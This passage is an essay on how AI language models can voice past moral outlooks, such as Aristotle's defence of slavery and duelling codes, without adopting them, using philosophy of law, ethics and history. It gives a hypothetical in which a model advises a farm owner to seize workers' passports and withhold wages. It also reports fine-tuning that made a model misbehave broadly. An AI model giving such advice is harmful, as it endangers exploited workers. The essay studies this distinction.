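# Representing a past value system without endorsing it in AI systems

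## What is the difference between depicting, ascribing and adopting a value?

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in the voice of people from the past. A student can question a simulated philosopher, a novelist can ask for an 1850s planter's dinner conversation, and a historian can ask what a Victorian editor would have thought decent. Nearly everyone now rejects some of the values these voices express. The people who build and use these systems want them to represent those values accurately without applying them when answering other users. Philosophers, historians and anthropologists faced the same problem with people long before language models existed. Much of the confusion about it comes from failing to distinguish three relations a speaker can have to a value: depicting it, ascribing it to somebody, and adopting it.

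Aristotle's defence of slavery as natural, in *Politics*, is a useful example because he argues openly and in a few pages. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019) notes that slaves considerably outnumbered male citizens in his society. His argument in Book I starts from the household, which needs both lifeless and living instruments. The slave is a living instrument who belongs wholly to his master. Aristotle argues by analogy that nature intends some people for that condition. In every composite thing, he claims, one element rules and another obeys, and in a healthy creature the soul rules the body to the advantage of both. Some people stand to others as body stands to soul. Their best work is bodily, and they can follow reasoning when they hear it but have none of their own; later in the book he says that the slave "has no deliberative faculty at all". Such people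 are slaves by nature, and for them slavery is "both expedient and right".

A summary of the text can easily omit Aristotle's opponents and the concessions he makes. He knew that some people held that the difference between slave and free exists only by law and is therefore unjust. According to the philosopher Karbowski, Aristotle uses two received opinions to set his agenda, builds his own account of the natural slave independently of them, and only then returns to discuss one of them. In that discussion, he concedes that although the custom of war makes slaves of captives, the war may have been unjust and a captive may not deserve to be a slave. He adds that master and slave have no common interest where mastery rests on law and force alone.

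### Three outputs and three ways to fail

Depicting a value means producing speech, thought or conduct that expresses it, as an actor or novelist does, without asserting it. Suppose a student tells a model to answer as Aristotle, and it writes: "Consider your own body. The soul commands it, and the body is no worse off for obeying. Some men are to others as the body is to the soul. They grasp a reason once they hear it, but they would never have found it, and a good master is a benefit to them." The model is depicting Aristotle's defense of slavery.

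Another student wants a line for her revision notes, and the model writes, "Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature." This is ascribing, which means stating that a person or society held a value. Whether the statement is true doesn't depend on the speaker's own values.

Now suppose that a farm owner, who has never mentioned Aristotle or asked the model to play a character, wants advice on managing seasonal workers from abroad. The model replies that people who do this kind of work are happier when others make their decisions, so the owner should keep their passports, choose their lodgings and hold back part of their wages in case they waste the money. The reply relies on the doctrine of natural slavery, though it names no philosopher. Adopting a value means being disposed to judge, advise and act by it when speaking for oneself, so a model disposed to answer this way has adopted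 the value.

Depicting, ascribing and adopting a value each go wrong in a different way. A depiction fails when it is unfaithful. An Aristotle who apologises for slavery as an unfortunate custom of his day is unfaithful, and so is a sneering Aristotle who thinks every captive deserves to be enslaved, since the real Aristotle conceded that some do not. An ascription fails when it is false. "Aristotle held that all slavery is just" is false because of that concession, and "nobody in Aristotle's time questioned slavery" is false because he answers people who did. Both statements are false whether an abolitionist or a slaveholder makes them.

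With adoption, accuracy is no defence. The advice to the farm owner might apply the doctrine consistently and with a good grasp of the *Politics*, and it would be worse advice for that. What has failed is the disposition behind it. (Adopting a good value is of course no failure at all, which is why developers try to instil some.)

### How the relations come apart

Historians of philosophy routinely ascribe values without adopting them. Callard (2020), in *Should We Cancel Aristotle?*, reports that Aristotle defended slavery as beneficial to the slave. On her reading, this doctrine follows from his view that human worth lies in virtue, that people acquire virtue as they grow up, and that some people cannot acquire it, so it can't be dismissed as a stray remark. She rejects the doctrine entirely but keeps his work on the syllabus, reading his words only as a report of what he believed, much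 as she might listen to a polite visitor from another planet.

Callard also thinks that Aristotle's ethics may contain truths that modern egalitarians have missed, for instance about aiming at extraordinary excellence. A reader can therefore adopt one part of an outlook while rejecting another. But if she is right that the inegalitarianism runs deep, the parts may be hard to separate, and somebody who adopts the ideal of excellence should check whether inegalitarian assumptions came with it.

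A speaker can also have a correct description and still depict badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told language models to perform as "an expert actor" and gave them a scene and a written profile of the character, including traits. The test set held 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other language models scored each performance, deducting points for every departure from the profile. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The performers often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression. Nothing suggests that they misread the profiles, but they could not turn them into convincing speech. The result applies only loosely to Aristotle, who argues calmly and means no harm by his own standards, unlike the test's villains. The models and the automatic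 raters also date from 2025.

A model can ascribe a value without depicting it, as when it declines to speak as a slaveholder but writes an accurate paragraph on what slaveholders believed. An actor can depict a value without being able to ascribe it accurately, as when he delivers a speech from the *Politics* well but fails an exam on it. People can also adopt a value without depicting or ascribing it. Plenty of people who have never read Aristotle think that some of their neighbours need a master. A speaker can even say "on Aristotle's principles you should not free him" without accepting those principles, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a detached statement.

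### What a language model is, and who speaks when it has no role

Applying the distinction to a language model takes some knowledge of how one works. Formally, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain, it is a conditional probability distribution,

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

which gives, for any sequence of words so far, the probability of each possible next word. (The units are really tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation.) A program draws one word from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until it predicts a vast collection of human text well. That collection includes novels, biographies and interviews, and nobody can predict the next line of a speech without some grasp of the speaker. Marks, Lindsey and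 Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, accordingly compare the trained model to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters. They call these characters personas.

Developers can turn such a model into a chatbot by placing an instruction ahead of the user's words. The instruction describes a character, such as "You are Aristotle" or "you are a helpful assistant", and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. Developers can also change the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to reinforce the replies they want and discourage the ones they don't. Commercial chatbots rely on both methods to produce the helpful Assistant, the persona that answers unless someone asks for another. Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as one character from the model's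 large repertoire, refined by fine-tuning, though they say they are unsure how complete this picture is.

The definition of adopting refers to a disposition that shows "when speaking for oneself", but Shanahan and colleagues deny that a chatbot has such a self. They write that it is "role-play all the way down" and that the underlying model has no authentic voice to reveal. If they are right, the speech in Aristotle's voice and the advice to the farm owner are both performances, and depicting may seem to be the only category left.

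The distinction survives even if a model has no true self, because it depends on a difference between what the model does under an assigned character and what it does when no character has been assigned (its out-of-role behaviour). The farm owner never asked the model to play a character. He takes the reply as advice, and his workers lose their passports whether or not there was a true self behind it. Shanahan and colleagues concede something similar, that the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look moot once role-play affects the world through the user or through tools such as email.

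"Disposition" can have an equally modest sense, meaning a pattern in what a system does across many circumstances, including ones that have not yet come up. Some philosophers think that belief and desire are nothing more than this. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* quotes Robert Stalnaker, for whom to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper calls such accounts narrow when they make no appeal to conscious experience. Others leave the question open. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says a system has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing and desiring, whatever else is going on inside it. Either view works for the farm owner's case, because saying that a model has adopted the doctrine of natural slavery is a prediction about its advice, and that prediction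 can be right even if the model believes and feels nothing.

Researchers who evaluate AI systems make a similar distinction between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Skill at depicting a value is a capability, and adopting one is a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need (2026)* found that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance, which is a reason to measure the two separately. Its four test dimensions included risk aversion and introversion but no moral value, so it supports the general distinction but does not address Aristotle's doctrine.

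### Why the speech cannot settle the matter

Take two models, one that has adopted the doctrine of natural slavery and one that has not, and tell both to speak as Aristotle. If they are competent, both will give the speech, because the instruction calls for it. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only when it is more probable under the first, and here the two probabilities,

P(speech | instruction, adopted) and P(speech | instruction, not adopted),

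are nearly equal. The speech says a good deal about the model's skill and almost nothing about which of the two models produced it. A refusal is not much more informative, since a model could decline to play Aristotle on Monday and advise the farm owner to collect passports on Tuesday.

To judge whether a human actor has adopted his character's values, we would look at what he does after the play. This is harder with a chatbot. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs (2025)* explains that in plain conversation a language model has no strong distinction between acting and talking, so when it asserts one thing and then the opposite, it is unclear which assertion should count as its true belief. The practical answer is to decide beforehand which outputs count. For adoption, those are the out-of-role outputs, because people rely on them as advice.

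Even then the test needs care, because asking a model whether it approves of slavery will mostly produce the approved answer. *Mind the Gap (2026)* describes a shift in recent research from survey questions to watching what models choose in detailed scenarios. For natural slavery, a good scenario would be one where the doctrine makes a difference but nobody mentions it, such as one about the farm owner's workers, or about an adult with a learning disability whose brother wants control of her money. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement (2026)* describes work in which researchers used prompts alone to steer models to different levels of a propensity, from −3 to +3. A measured tendency therefore belongs to a model together with its instructions, so a test for adoption has to leave out the role instruction.

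One reply is also too little evidence to show whether a model has adopted a value. A better standard might be consistency across many replies, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for matters of fact in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three fields and gave each model 16 differently worded requests about every case, for example whether a given patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some requests were for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single number, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time; for weaker models, it did much less well. This is good evidence that capable models have stable dispositions about matters of fact, but the experiment did not test values, so the figures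 may not carry over to them. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether such a disposition belongs to the model, to a single conversation or to a persona.

That last uncertainty is why historical voices are a worry. The same weights produce the speech and the advice, and a role can affect what a model says outside it. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after fine-tuning on archaic bird names, stated that the United States has 38 states, as though the Assistant were in the nineteenth century, although nobody had asked it to play a character from that period. This error was about a fact rather than a value, and most experiments on whether models believe what they say in a role also test factual statements, including *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say? (2026)*. But Marks and colleagues also report that while fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave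 badly in general, this does not happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. An explicit request to play Aristotle might similarly keep his values within the role, or it might not, in which case a model that gets better at giving Aristotle's speech might also become more likely to give the farm owner Aristotle's advice.

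## How can a speaker state a norm without being committed to it?

A request to play Aristotle can keep his values inside the role only if a speaker can use the terms of a value system without adopting it. Ordinary speech suggests that this is possible. When a historian writes of a nineteenth-century officer, "By the code of honour, he had to accept the duel", no one thinks she approves of duelling. Yet "had to" expresses obligation, and philosophers disagree a good deal about what she is doing when she uses it.

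### Hare's inverted commas

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare argued that moral words exist to guide choices, so anyone who sincerely judges "I ought to do X" also assents to the command "Let me do X". People who say "ought" but feel no inclination to act look like counterexamples. Hare answered that the sentence is only sometimes a value judgement. It may instead state a sociological fact, that the generally accepted standard requires X, or a psychological one, that the speaker feels obliged. Hare calls the use "inverted-commas" when the speaker merely alludes to other people's value judgements. A clerk at a Victorian publisher who sees no harm in a novel might warn his employer that it isn't decent, meaning only that the subscribers would call it indecent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare's theory is unlikely to be accepted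 as logically valid in the long run, but the inverted-commas use can be accepted without it.

On this reading, the historian's sentence reports what officers thought, which can't be quite right. Suppose the code let a gentleman ignore a challenge from anyone who owed him money, and the challenger owed the officer money, but both men had forgotten the debt and nobody else knew of it until the historian found the ledger. Everyone believed the officer had to accept the challenge, although the code didn't require him to.

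Legal theorists ran into the same difficulty. Carpentier recounts in *Legal Statements* (2023) how Martin Golding used Hare's idea to interpret Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who held that legal scholars describe the law in "ought" sentences without issuing orders. On Golding's reading, the scholars only mention the word "ought", as if quoting it. Kelsen rejected this reading when Hart put it to him in Berkeley, insisting that legal statements describe what the words of a law mean. Hart then suggested a comparison with an interpreter. A German officer in a prison camp orders the prisoners to stand up, and the interpreter calls out "Stand up!" in English. The interpreter uses the words, but the officer gives the order. Eugenio Bulygin objected that a translation doesn't describe anything, unless "stand up" is short for "the officer said 'stand up'", in which case the interpreter is quoting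 again. That is a fair objection on Kelsen's behalf, since he wanted descriptions. Someone who wants to give a dead person a voice can accept it, because the example still shows that a speaker can voice even an imperative without being its source.

### Inside and outside a rule

H. L. A. Hart's own account starts by distinguishing internal and external points of view on rules. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines someone who watches a traffic signal for a while and reports only that cars will probably stop when it turns red. This person treats the light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, and misses that the drivers see it as a reason to stop. People who use a rule to guide themselves and to criticise others take what Hart calls the internal point of view. An observer who doesn't accept the rule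 takes an external one, but he can still report that the drivers accept it and how they regard people who break it.

In the case of the duel, the austere observer can say that regiments usually shun officers who refuse a challenge. A more informative observer says that officers saw refusal as a breach of duty and thought the shunning deserved. The officer's friend, speaking from inside the code, says "You must accept." Hart also shows that the historian's "had to" is ambiguous. A man who hands over his money at gunpoint was obliged to do it, but he had no obligation to. An officer who feared ruin may have been obliged to fight in the same sense, so the historian adds "by the code of honour" to make clear that the officer had an obligation under that code.

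According to Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), Hart saw accepting a rule as a practical attitude that does not require moral approval. On this reading, someone who accepts a rule intends to conform to it, criticises people who don't, doesn't object when others criticise them, and uses words like "ought" and "wrong" in doing so. A judge might accept the law just to collect his salary. Hart called acceptance a "standing disposition", which brings it very close to adopting a value. An officer who privately thinks duelling idiotic, but fights when challenged and shuns anyone who refuses, has accepted the code, and his doubts do not lessen the harm to the men he shoots.

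Hart's example of teaching Roman law doesn't fit easily on either side of his division. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the book's next chapter, he says that applying a legal system that is no longer in force is usually futile, like scoring a game by rules nobody accepts, but he allows exceptions. A vivid way to teach Roman law is to speak as if it were still in force and solve problems in its terms. A White Russian exile may also claim property under a Tsarist inheritance rule because he rejects the revolution that abolished it. The teacher and the exile can both say, in the same tone, that a certain house belongs to a certain heir. The exile accepts the rule he is applying, while the teacher speaks as an insider would without accepting Roman law.

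### Raz and the vegetarian's dinner

Joseph Raz's category of detached statements fits the teacher. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes in full his best-known case, from *Practical Reason and Norms*. Raz, a meat-eater, goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and tells him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz neither believes nor claims that the meat gives his friend a reason to avoid the dish. He is saying what his friend ought to do from a vegetarian's point of view, and the friend understands this. In a second case, from *The Authority of Law*, an Orthodox Jew who knows little Rabbinical law asks a Catholic expert on it what he should do, and the Catholic tells him.

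The dinner guest hasn't endorsed vegetarianism, since he can eat the dish without hypocrisy, while a vegetarian who had said the same words could not. Such statements don't report anyone's beliefs either. The Catholic's answer, for example, may concern a point that none of his friend's fellow believers has considered. Its truth depends on what Rabbinical law requires, which McBride notes can be difficult to interpret. The answer is also practical, because the friend asked what to do and can act on it. Carpentier says that a detached statement has normative weight in the listener's deliberation, although the speaker does not share the point of view from which he speaks.

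The historian's sentence passes the same tests. It is true if the code, applied to the facts, required the officer to accept, and the forgotten debt would make it false whatever the regiment believed. She can also call the code barbarous without contradicting herself. The only difference is that she isn't advising anyone, because the officer is dead.

Raz distinguished this kind of statement from a conditional, though a sceptic may suspect that it is just a conditional with its first half left out. Landay (2023) explains the distinction in *Why There is No Problem of Normative Legal Language*, a master's thesis critical of Raz. Anyone can say "If you accept vegetarianism, you shouldn't eat meat" without taking up a particular point of view. Someone who says "Speaking from a vegetarian's point of view, you ought not to eat meat" takes up that point of view and asserts the norm from within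 it. Raz compared this to a scientist speaking on the assumption that a theory is valid.

McBride thinks a conditional will do after all, provided that "ought" governs the whole of it. Let I stand for "he intends to follow the code", D for "he accepts the duel" and O for "it ought to be that". The two candidates are

I → O(D)

and

O(I → D).

The first formula is unacceptable, because anyone who formed the intention would acquire a real duty to fight. By the same logic, a man who intended to be a serial killer ought to murder several people. The second formula requires only consistency, which a duellist can achieve by fighting or by giving up the code. Given the moral rule against killing, he should give up the code.

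This neatly shows how a norm can be stated while leaving room to reject it, but it fits the historian's sentence less well. An officer who despised the code, never meant to follow it, and refused the challenge satisfies the second formula, since his conduct was consistent with his intentions. But the historian would want to say that he failed by the standards of the code, and the formula leaves that out.

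Other critics doubt that there is anything to analyse. McBride quotes one who calls detached statements "either pointless or uninformative". *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* uses Hare's view against Raz. Hare thought that asserting a moral "ought" while disowning the attitude that goes with it should sound as absurd as "It's raining, but I don't believe it". The paper finds Raz's supposed examples of detachment inadequate. Carpentier points to a simpler account, on which calling a norm valid means only that it belongs to a certain system. On that account, calling it valid involves no commitment, and Raz's special category is unnecessary.

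These critics can all accept that a meat-eater can warn his friend without becoming a vegetarian. Their dispute is about how to analyse the warning, so a reader who only wants to know whether such speech is possible doesn't need to resolve it.

Saying what the code requires is harder when the code doesn't settle the question. Landay describes *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company*, in which thieves had robbed a passenger's private cabin. Precedent made innkeepers liable for thefts from guests' rooms but did not make railways liable for thefts from sleeping berths, and no rule covered steamboats. Landay uses the case to argue against Raz's "legal man", an imaginary person whose morality is identical with the law and who has worked out all its consequences. No such complete point of view exists. A code of honour is even vaguer than the law. It may not settle, for example, whether an anonymous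 letter to a newspaper calls for a challenge. Anyone speaking from within the code therefore has to extend it, which takes more than a list of its rules.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Extending a code of honour requires its vocabulary, but words such as "honourable", "cowardly" and "chaste" are awkward for a speaker who doesn't endorse the code. Philosophers call the concepts behind these words thick, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "ought". "Chaste", for example, both describes a person's sexual conduct and praises it. If an outsider could keep the description and drop the praise, Hare's inverted commas would be enough to let him use the word without endorsing the code.

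John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) argues that an outsider may be unable to learn which acts a community calls honourable without understanding why anyone admires them. The acts may share no neutral feature that he could look for in new cases. Suppose the community calls it honourable to repay a gambling debt before the tailor's bill, to decline a pension and to fight a man over a remark about one's sister. Described neutrally, these acts have little in common that many dishonourable acts lack. They belong together only because of the word's evaluative point, so an outsider who ignores that point will misapply the word when he moves beyond the examples he was given.

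McDowell asks the outsider only to try to make sense of the community's admiration, which is possible without feeling it. Bernard Williams emphasized this difference in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He agreed that an observer can't learn a thick concept as just an odd way of sorting neutral facts, and has to grasp its evaluative point in imagination. But a sympathetic observer can do that, and can predict how the locals will use the word, without holding their values. Williams called this the ethnographic stance.

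He also compared the observer to a visitor at a school where only pupils may use the slang name for one of the buildings. The visitor can know which building the name refers to and whether a pupil who uses it is telling the truth, but he can't use the name when speaking for himself without passing himself off as a member of the school.

A. W. Moore later called the two conditions disengaged and engaged grasp of a thick concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand people who apply it. Someone with an engaged grasp can also do this, but is enough at home with the concept to use it in their own thinking and in running their affairs. For example, an atheist with a disengaged grasp of the Sabbath can know in detail what would break it without observing it. In the previous section's terms, engaged grasp involves adopting the value, while disengaged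 grasp is a capability that both good depiction and accurate ascription draw on.

Philosophers have not settled whether the description and the evaluation are inseparable. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, in "From Thick to Thin" (2009), argue that one can analyse a thick concept into thin evaluation and description while admitting that the evaluation helps determine which cases the concept covers. Pekka Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), denies that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. People who think that "chaste" embodies a bad sexual ethic understand the word well enough to object to it, and he thinks speakers usually convey the praise by using the word. McDowell's argument also depends on its claim that the neutral feature is missing, which a few well-chosen examples can't establish for every thick word.

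Williams has the better case on the narrower question of whether a person can understand values without sharing them. McDowell's argument doesn't contradict him, and a good historian of duelling can tell which insults called for a duel without endorsing duelling. R. G. Collingwood's re-enactment, in which a historian rethinks a past person's thought, requires even closer engagement with that person's view. Whether a person can stay disengaged through years of fluent practice remains an open question, which conceptual analysis can't settle.

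A language model learns thick words from text in which people apply them, argue about them and defend them, so it has far more evidence to learn from than the man watching the traffic signal. If a model could apply "honourable" as an officer of 1820 would, even to cases no officer ever met, McDowell's argument would suggest that it had somehow tracked the point of the word. That would not show that the model was disposed to base its advice on the officer's idea of honour.

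### Fiction, and where readers balk

In the examples so far, the speaker has always been claiming something, so the dinner guest is wrong if the dish turns out to be tofu. A novelist who writes a duellist's speech, or a chatbot that answers as a duellist, makes no such claim. John Searle explained why in "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975). A person who asserts something is committed to its truth, to having evidence for it, and to believing it. Searle says that a novelist can write the same kind of sentence without these commitments because she is only pretending to assert it, with no intent to deceive, under conventions that suspend the usual rules. In a first-person story, the author pretends to be somebody else making assertions, as Conan Doyle does with Dr Watson.

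Searle concluded that no feature of a text marks it as fiction, because the same words could be a sincere report if the author used them that way. He also concluded that a work of fiction can contain real assertions, and he took Tolstoy's opening remark about happy and unhappy families in *Anna Karenina* to be one. A simulated officer can likewise mix pretence with information. Nobody asserts anything when he calls his opponent a scoundrel. But if he explains that a gentleman could not refuse a challenge from an equal, a student will probably write it down as a fact about 1820, and a false explanation will mislead her as a false ascription would.

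Although pretending is easy, readers sometimes refuse to do it. David Hume noticed this in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), writing about the ancient poets. He thought their mistaken astronomy and theology hardly spoil a poem for later readers. But where a poet describes vicious conduct without marking it as blameworthy, Hume writes, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments". Philosophers now call this imaginative resistance. Kendall Walton's standard example is a story which states, as plain narration, that Giselda did right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers don't accept this claim, even if they would accept a narrator's statement that dragons exist.

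Hume's "cannot" and "nor is it proper" are two different explanations. In "The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance" (2000), Tamar Gendler favored the second, arguing that readers are mainly unwilling. To support this, she wrote a story in which twelve stops being the sum of two primes. Readers go along with it, so impossibility alone can't explain why they resist the claim about Giselda. She thought they resist because the author seems to be inviting them to apply the principle to real baby girls.

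This can't be the full explanation, because readers also resist Stephen Yablo's example of a story whose narrator says that a five-pointed maple leaf is oval, and they have no moral objection to oval leaves. Gendler later conceded that inability plays a part in some cases. Her original explanation still seems right for many moral cases, in which a reader suspects that the author means what the story says.

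Readers can easily imagine a village where everyone believes that Giselda did right, but they resist when a narrator who is not a character in the story says so. A novelist can therefore depict a repugnant morality in full, with its best arguments, without asking readers to imagine that it is correct.

### Marking a point of view and leaving it

All of this speech relies on the audience knowing whose point of view is being expressed. In Raz's dinner example, the speaker doesn't have to announce it, because the friend knows that the speaker eats meat. A stranger across the table would take him for a vegetarian. Readers of a chatbot's reply are often in the stranger's position, since people can share the reply without the instruction that prompted it. Developers' rules about sincere and performed speech also depend on some marker of whose view is being expressed. "By the code of honour" is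 a good marker because it is part of the sentence and gets copied with it.

A marker does little for a speaker who can't step outside the point of view it names. The historian can give her own answer about whether the officer should have fought, and the teacher of Roman law follows modern law outside the classroom. The White Russian might preface every claim with "under the law of the Tsars" and still want the house. A person or a machine can be tested after the role is over by having a man ask what to do about a colleague who insulted him at work. If the answer still treats the insult as something he must avenge, the speaker has not stepped outside the code.

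## Can a historian rethink a past person's reasons without coming to share them?

A historian can know everything the code of honour required and still not know why a particular officer accepted a particular challenge to a duel. The philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood thought that to find out, she has to think the officer's thoughts again for herself. He called this re-enactment, and it demands much more than stating what a code requires. Raz's dinner guest can warn his vegetarian friend that a dish contains meat without working through the reasons for vegetarianism. But a historian who has worked through a slaveholder's reasoning until it makes sense to her seems much closer to agreeing with him.

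### The inside of an event

In *The Idea of History*, published posthumously in 1946, Collingwood distinguishes the outside of an event from its inside. The outside is what can be described as bodies moving, such as Caesar and some other men crossing a river called the Rubicon. The inside is the thought, in this case Caesar's defiance of Republican law. A historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar wants to know what thought led Brutus to do it, whereas a chemist who asks why a piece of litmus paper turned pink wants to know on what kinds of occasion litmus paper does that.

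What Collingwood called the "inside" of Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon is what the crossing meant to a Roman who knew the law, and a historian can learn that from evidence. Some early critics thought the word implied that historians have telepathy, a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) rejects.

A historian also has to know what problem the person was trying to solve. In *An Autobiography* (1939), Collingwood argued that nobody can tell what a statement means without knowing the question it answers. Someone who says the contents of a box are both one thing and many things seems to contradict himself, until we learn that the box holds one chess set and many chessmen. This makes old texts hard to understand, because authors write for contemporaries who are already asking the question, and seldom state it.

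Collingwood used the same logic of question and answer on Hadrian's Wall, which archaeologists had vaguely called a frontier defence. He asked how it was supposed to work, saw that soldiers could not have fought from the top, and concluded that it was a raised walk for sentries. Since raiders could sail round the end of the wall, he reasoned that there should also have been watchtowers along the Cumberland coast. Old reports did describe some, but everyone had forgotten about them.

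### An emperor's edict, step by step

Collingwood illustrates re-enactment with a historian reading an edict in the Theodosian Code, a fifth-century collection of Roman imperial laws. He doesn't say which edict, but one that Constantine issued in 332 can serve as an example. It orders anyone who has taken in another landowner's tenant farmer to send the man back and to pay the tax due on him for the time he stayed. Tenants who plan to run away may be chained like slaves. Being able to translate the Latin gives the historian only what Collingwood calls philological knowledge.

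She first works out the situation as Constantine saw it. On the usual account, the treasury taxed an estate partly by the number of farmers registered there, so a farmer who left put the revenue at risk. She then asks what she could do if the problem were hers. An emperor might reassess estates whenever people moved, tax farmers wherever they happened to live, or accept the loss. Next she looks for reasons to prefer one course. Reassessment requires many honest officials. Sending a man home requires only a complaint from the landlord who lost him, and charging the landlord who took him in removes the profit in hiding him. She can now see why chaining a free farmer looked sensible to someone trying to keep the tax rolls stable. Each step is a conjecture until she finds evidence for it, but this is the kind of work Collingwood had in mind.

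Collingwood also claimed that the historian ends up with the emperor's own thought, not just one like it. An imaginary objector in his book says this is impossible, since two people's acts of thinking are two acts. Collingwood answers with Euclid's proposition that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. He argues that someone who thinks this for five seconds performs one act of thought, not five, and that if his attention wanders for three seconds and he comes back to it, he revives the same act. If an act can survive a gap in one person's thinking, Collingwood sees no reason why it can't survive the gap between Euclid and a modern reader.

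That last step is the weakest, because the five-second case depends on a single thinker throughout. Robson (2024) notes in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History* that philosophers have mostly ignored or rejected the claim that the very act of thought is revived. In the Stanford entry's more modest reading of Collingwood, the two thinkers share the content of the thought, so two people who go through the same syllogism have the same thought.

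Plato is a better example than Euclid for anyone worried that rethinking a person's reasons means adopting them, because a reader who follows Euclid's proof will normally accept its conclusion. Collingwood says that when he follows Plato's argument that knowledge is more than sensation, he is going through Plato's argument itself, and that this would still be true if he knew how to refute it. The historian can therefore repeat the reasoning from premises to conclusion without believing the conclusion.

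### Criticism and encapsulation

In Collingwood's view, a historian judges a past thought while she rethinks it, because she uses everything she knows. He denied that this re-enactment is a "passive surrender to the spell of another's mind". He also thought it a complete mistake to suppose that historians merely find out what somebody thought and leave others to decide whether it was true.

To see why Constantine preferred one measure to another, a historian has to weigh the reasons for each, which is already a way of judging them. She may notice that his edict depends on landlords reporting one another, and that his reasoning leaves out the farmers' interests. But she will notice the second point only if she thinks those interests count. A historian who thought they didn't could rethink the edict just as carefully and find nothing wrong with it. Critical re-enactment therefore keeps the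 historian from adopting the emperor's view without judging it, but she may still be persuaded by it.

Collingwood answers more fully in *An Autobiography*, with an idea he calls incapsulation, now usually spelled encapsulation. At the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Nelson wore decorations that made him an easy target for French marksmen. The story goes that someone advised him to cover them up, and he replied that he had won them in honour and in honour would die with them. Collingwood says that to understand this reply, he has to imagine himself on the deck, ask "Shall I change my coat?" and give Nelson's answer. He says the words mean nothing to him unless he can think that thought for himself, at least for a moment.

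Collingwood says that no problem in historical method gave him more trouble than how a historian who rethinks Nelson's thought differs from Nelson. He answers that the thought has a different context. He pictures himself as a small boy in his father's study, absorbed in the battle. The boy's own questions are whether to go on reading and what the deck looked like, and Nelson's words answer neither. He also knows all along that the battle was ninety years ago and that the carpet is not the Atlantic. This knowledge contradicts Nelson's thought and keeps it from affecting the rest of the boy's life. A person with an encapsulated thought therefore really thinks it, but as an answer to someone else's question.

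*The Idea of History* deals with a similar objection, that a historian who rethinks the thoughts of Thomas Becket, the murdered archbishop, would become Becket. Collingwood replies that the historian knows she is her present self rethinking Becket's thought, and that without this knowledge she wouldn't be thinking historically.

Encapsulation describes how someone can think a thought without adopting it, because an encapsulated thought plays no part in the thinker's own judgements and actions. But the Nelson example makes this look easier than it is, because the boy on the carpet will never have to decide whether to cover his medals. A historian who has spent a year studying Constantine's edict might own a farm and lose seasonal workers to a neighbour. She would then face a question quite like the emperor's, with his answer already in mind. She couldn't conclude that his answer is a bad one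 just from knowing that he died seventeen centuries ago. She would need her own view of what landowners may do to workers.

Encapsulated thoughts still have effects. Elsewhere in *An Autobiography*, Collingwood compares them to the desire to smoke in a man who has given up smoking. The desire survives and affects him, but he no longer acts on it by smoking. Collingwood was describing how a past way of life persists inside a later one, but the comparison suggests that encapsulation may take continued effort. Whether people reliably manage it is a question for psychology, and Collingwood offers no evidence beyond his own experience.

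### Do reasons explain an action or only justify it?

William Dray, a Canadian philosopher, turned Collingwood's idea into a theory of explanation in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). Dray held that we explain an action by showing that it was the thing to do for the reasons the agent had. He took one example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan. In 1688 Louis XIV eased his military pressure on Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England and take the throne. Trevelyan thought this a disastrous mistake, and explained that Louis had expected an invasion to plunge England into a long civil war while France did as it liked on the Continent. Louis was wrong, but his decision makes sense once we know what he expected.

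Dray was arguing against Carl Hempel, who had claimed in "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942) that historians' explanations depend on general laws even when historians don't mention them. A single counterexample would refute a law that rulers in Louis's position always withdraw. Dray thought Trevelyan needed only a principle of action, that withdrawing is the thing to do in such a position. That principle could be sound even if many rulers ignored it.

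Hempel replied that Dray had shown how to justify an action and had not explained why it occurred. Set out in full, Dray's explanation has two premises:

Louis was in a situation of type C.

In a situation of type C, the thing to do is x.

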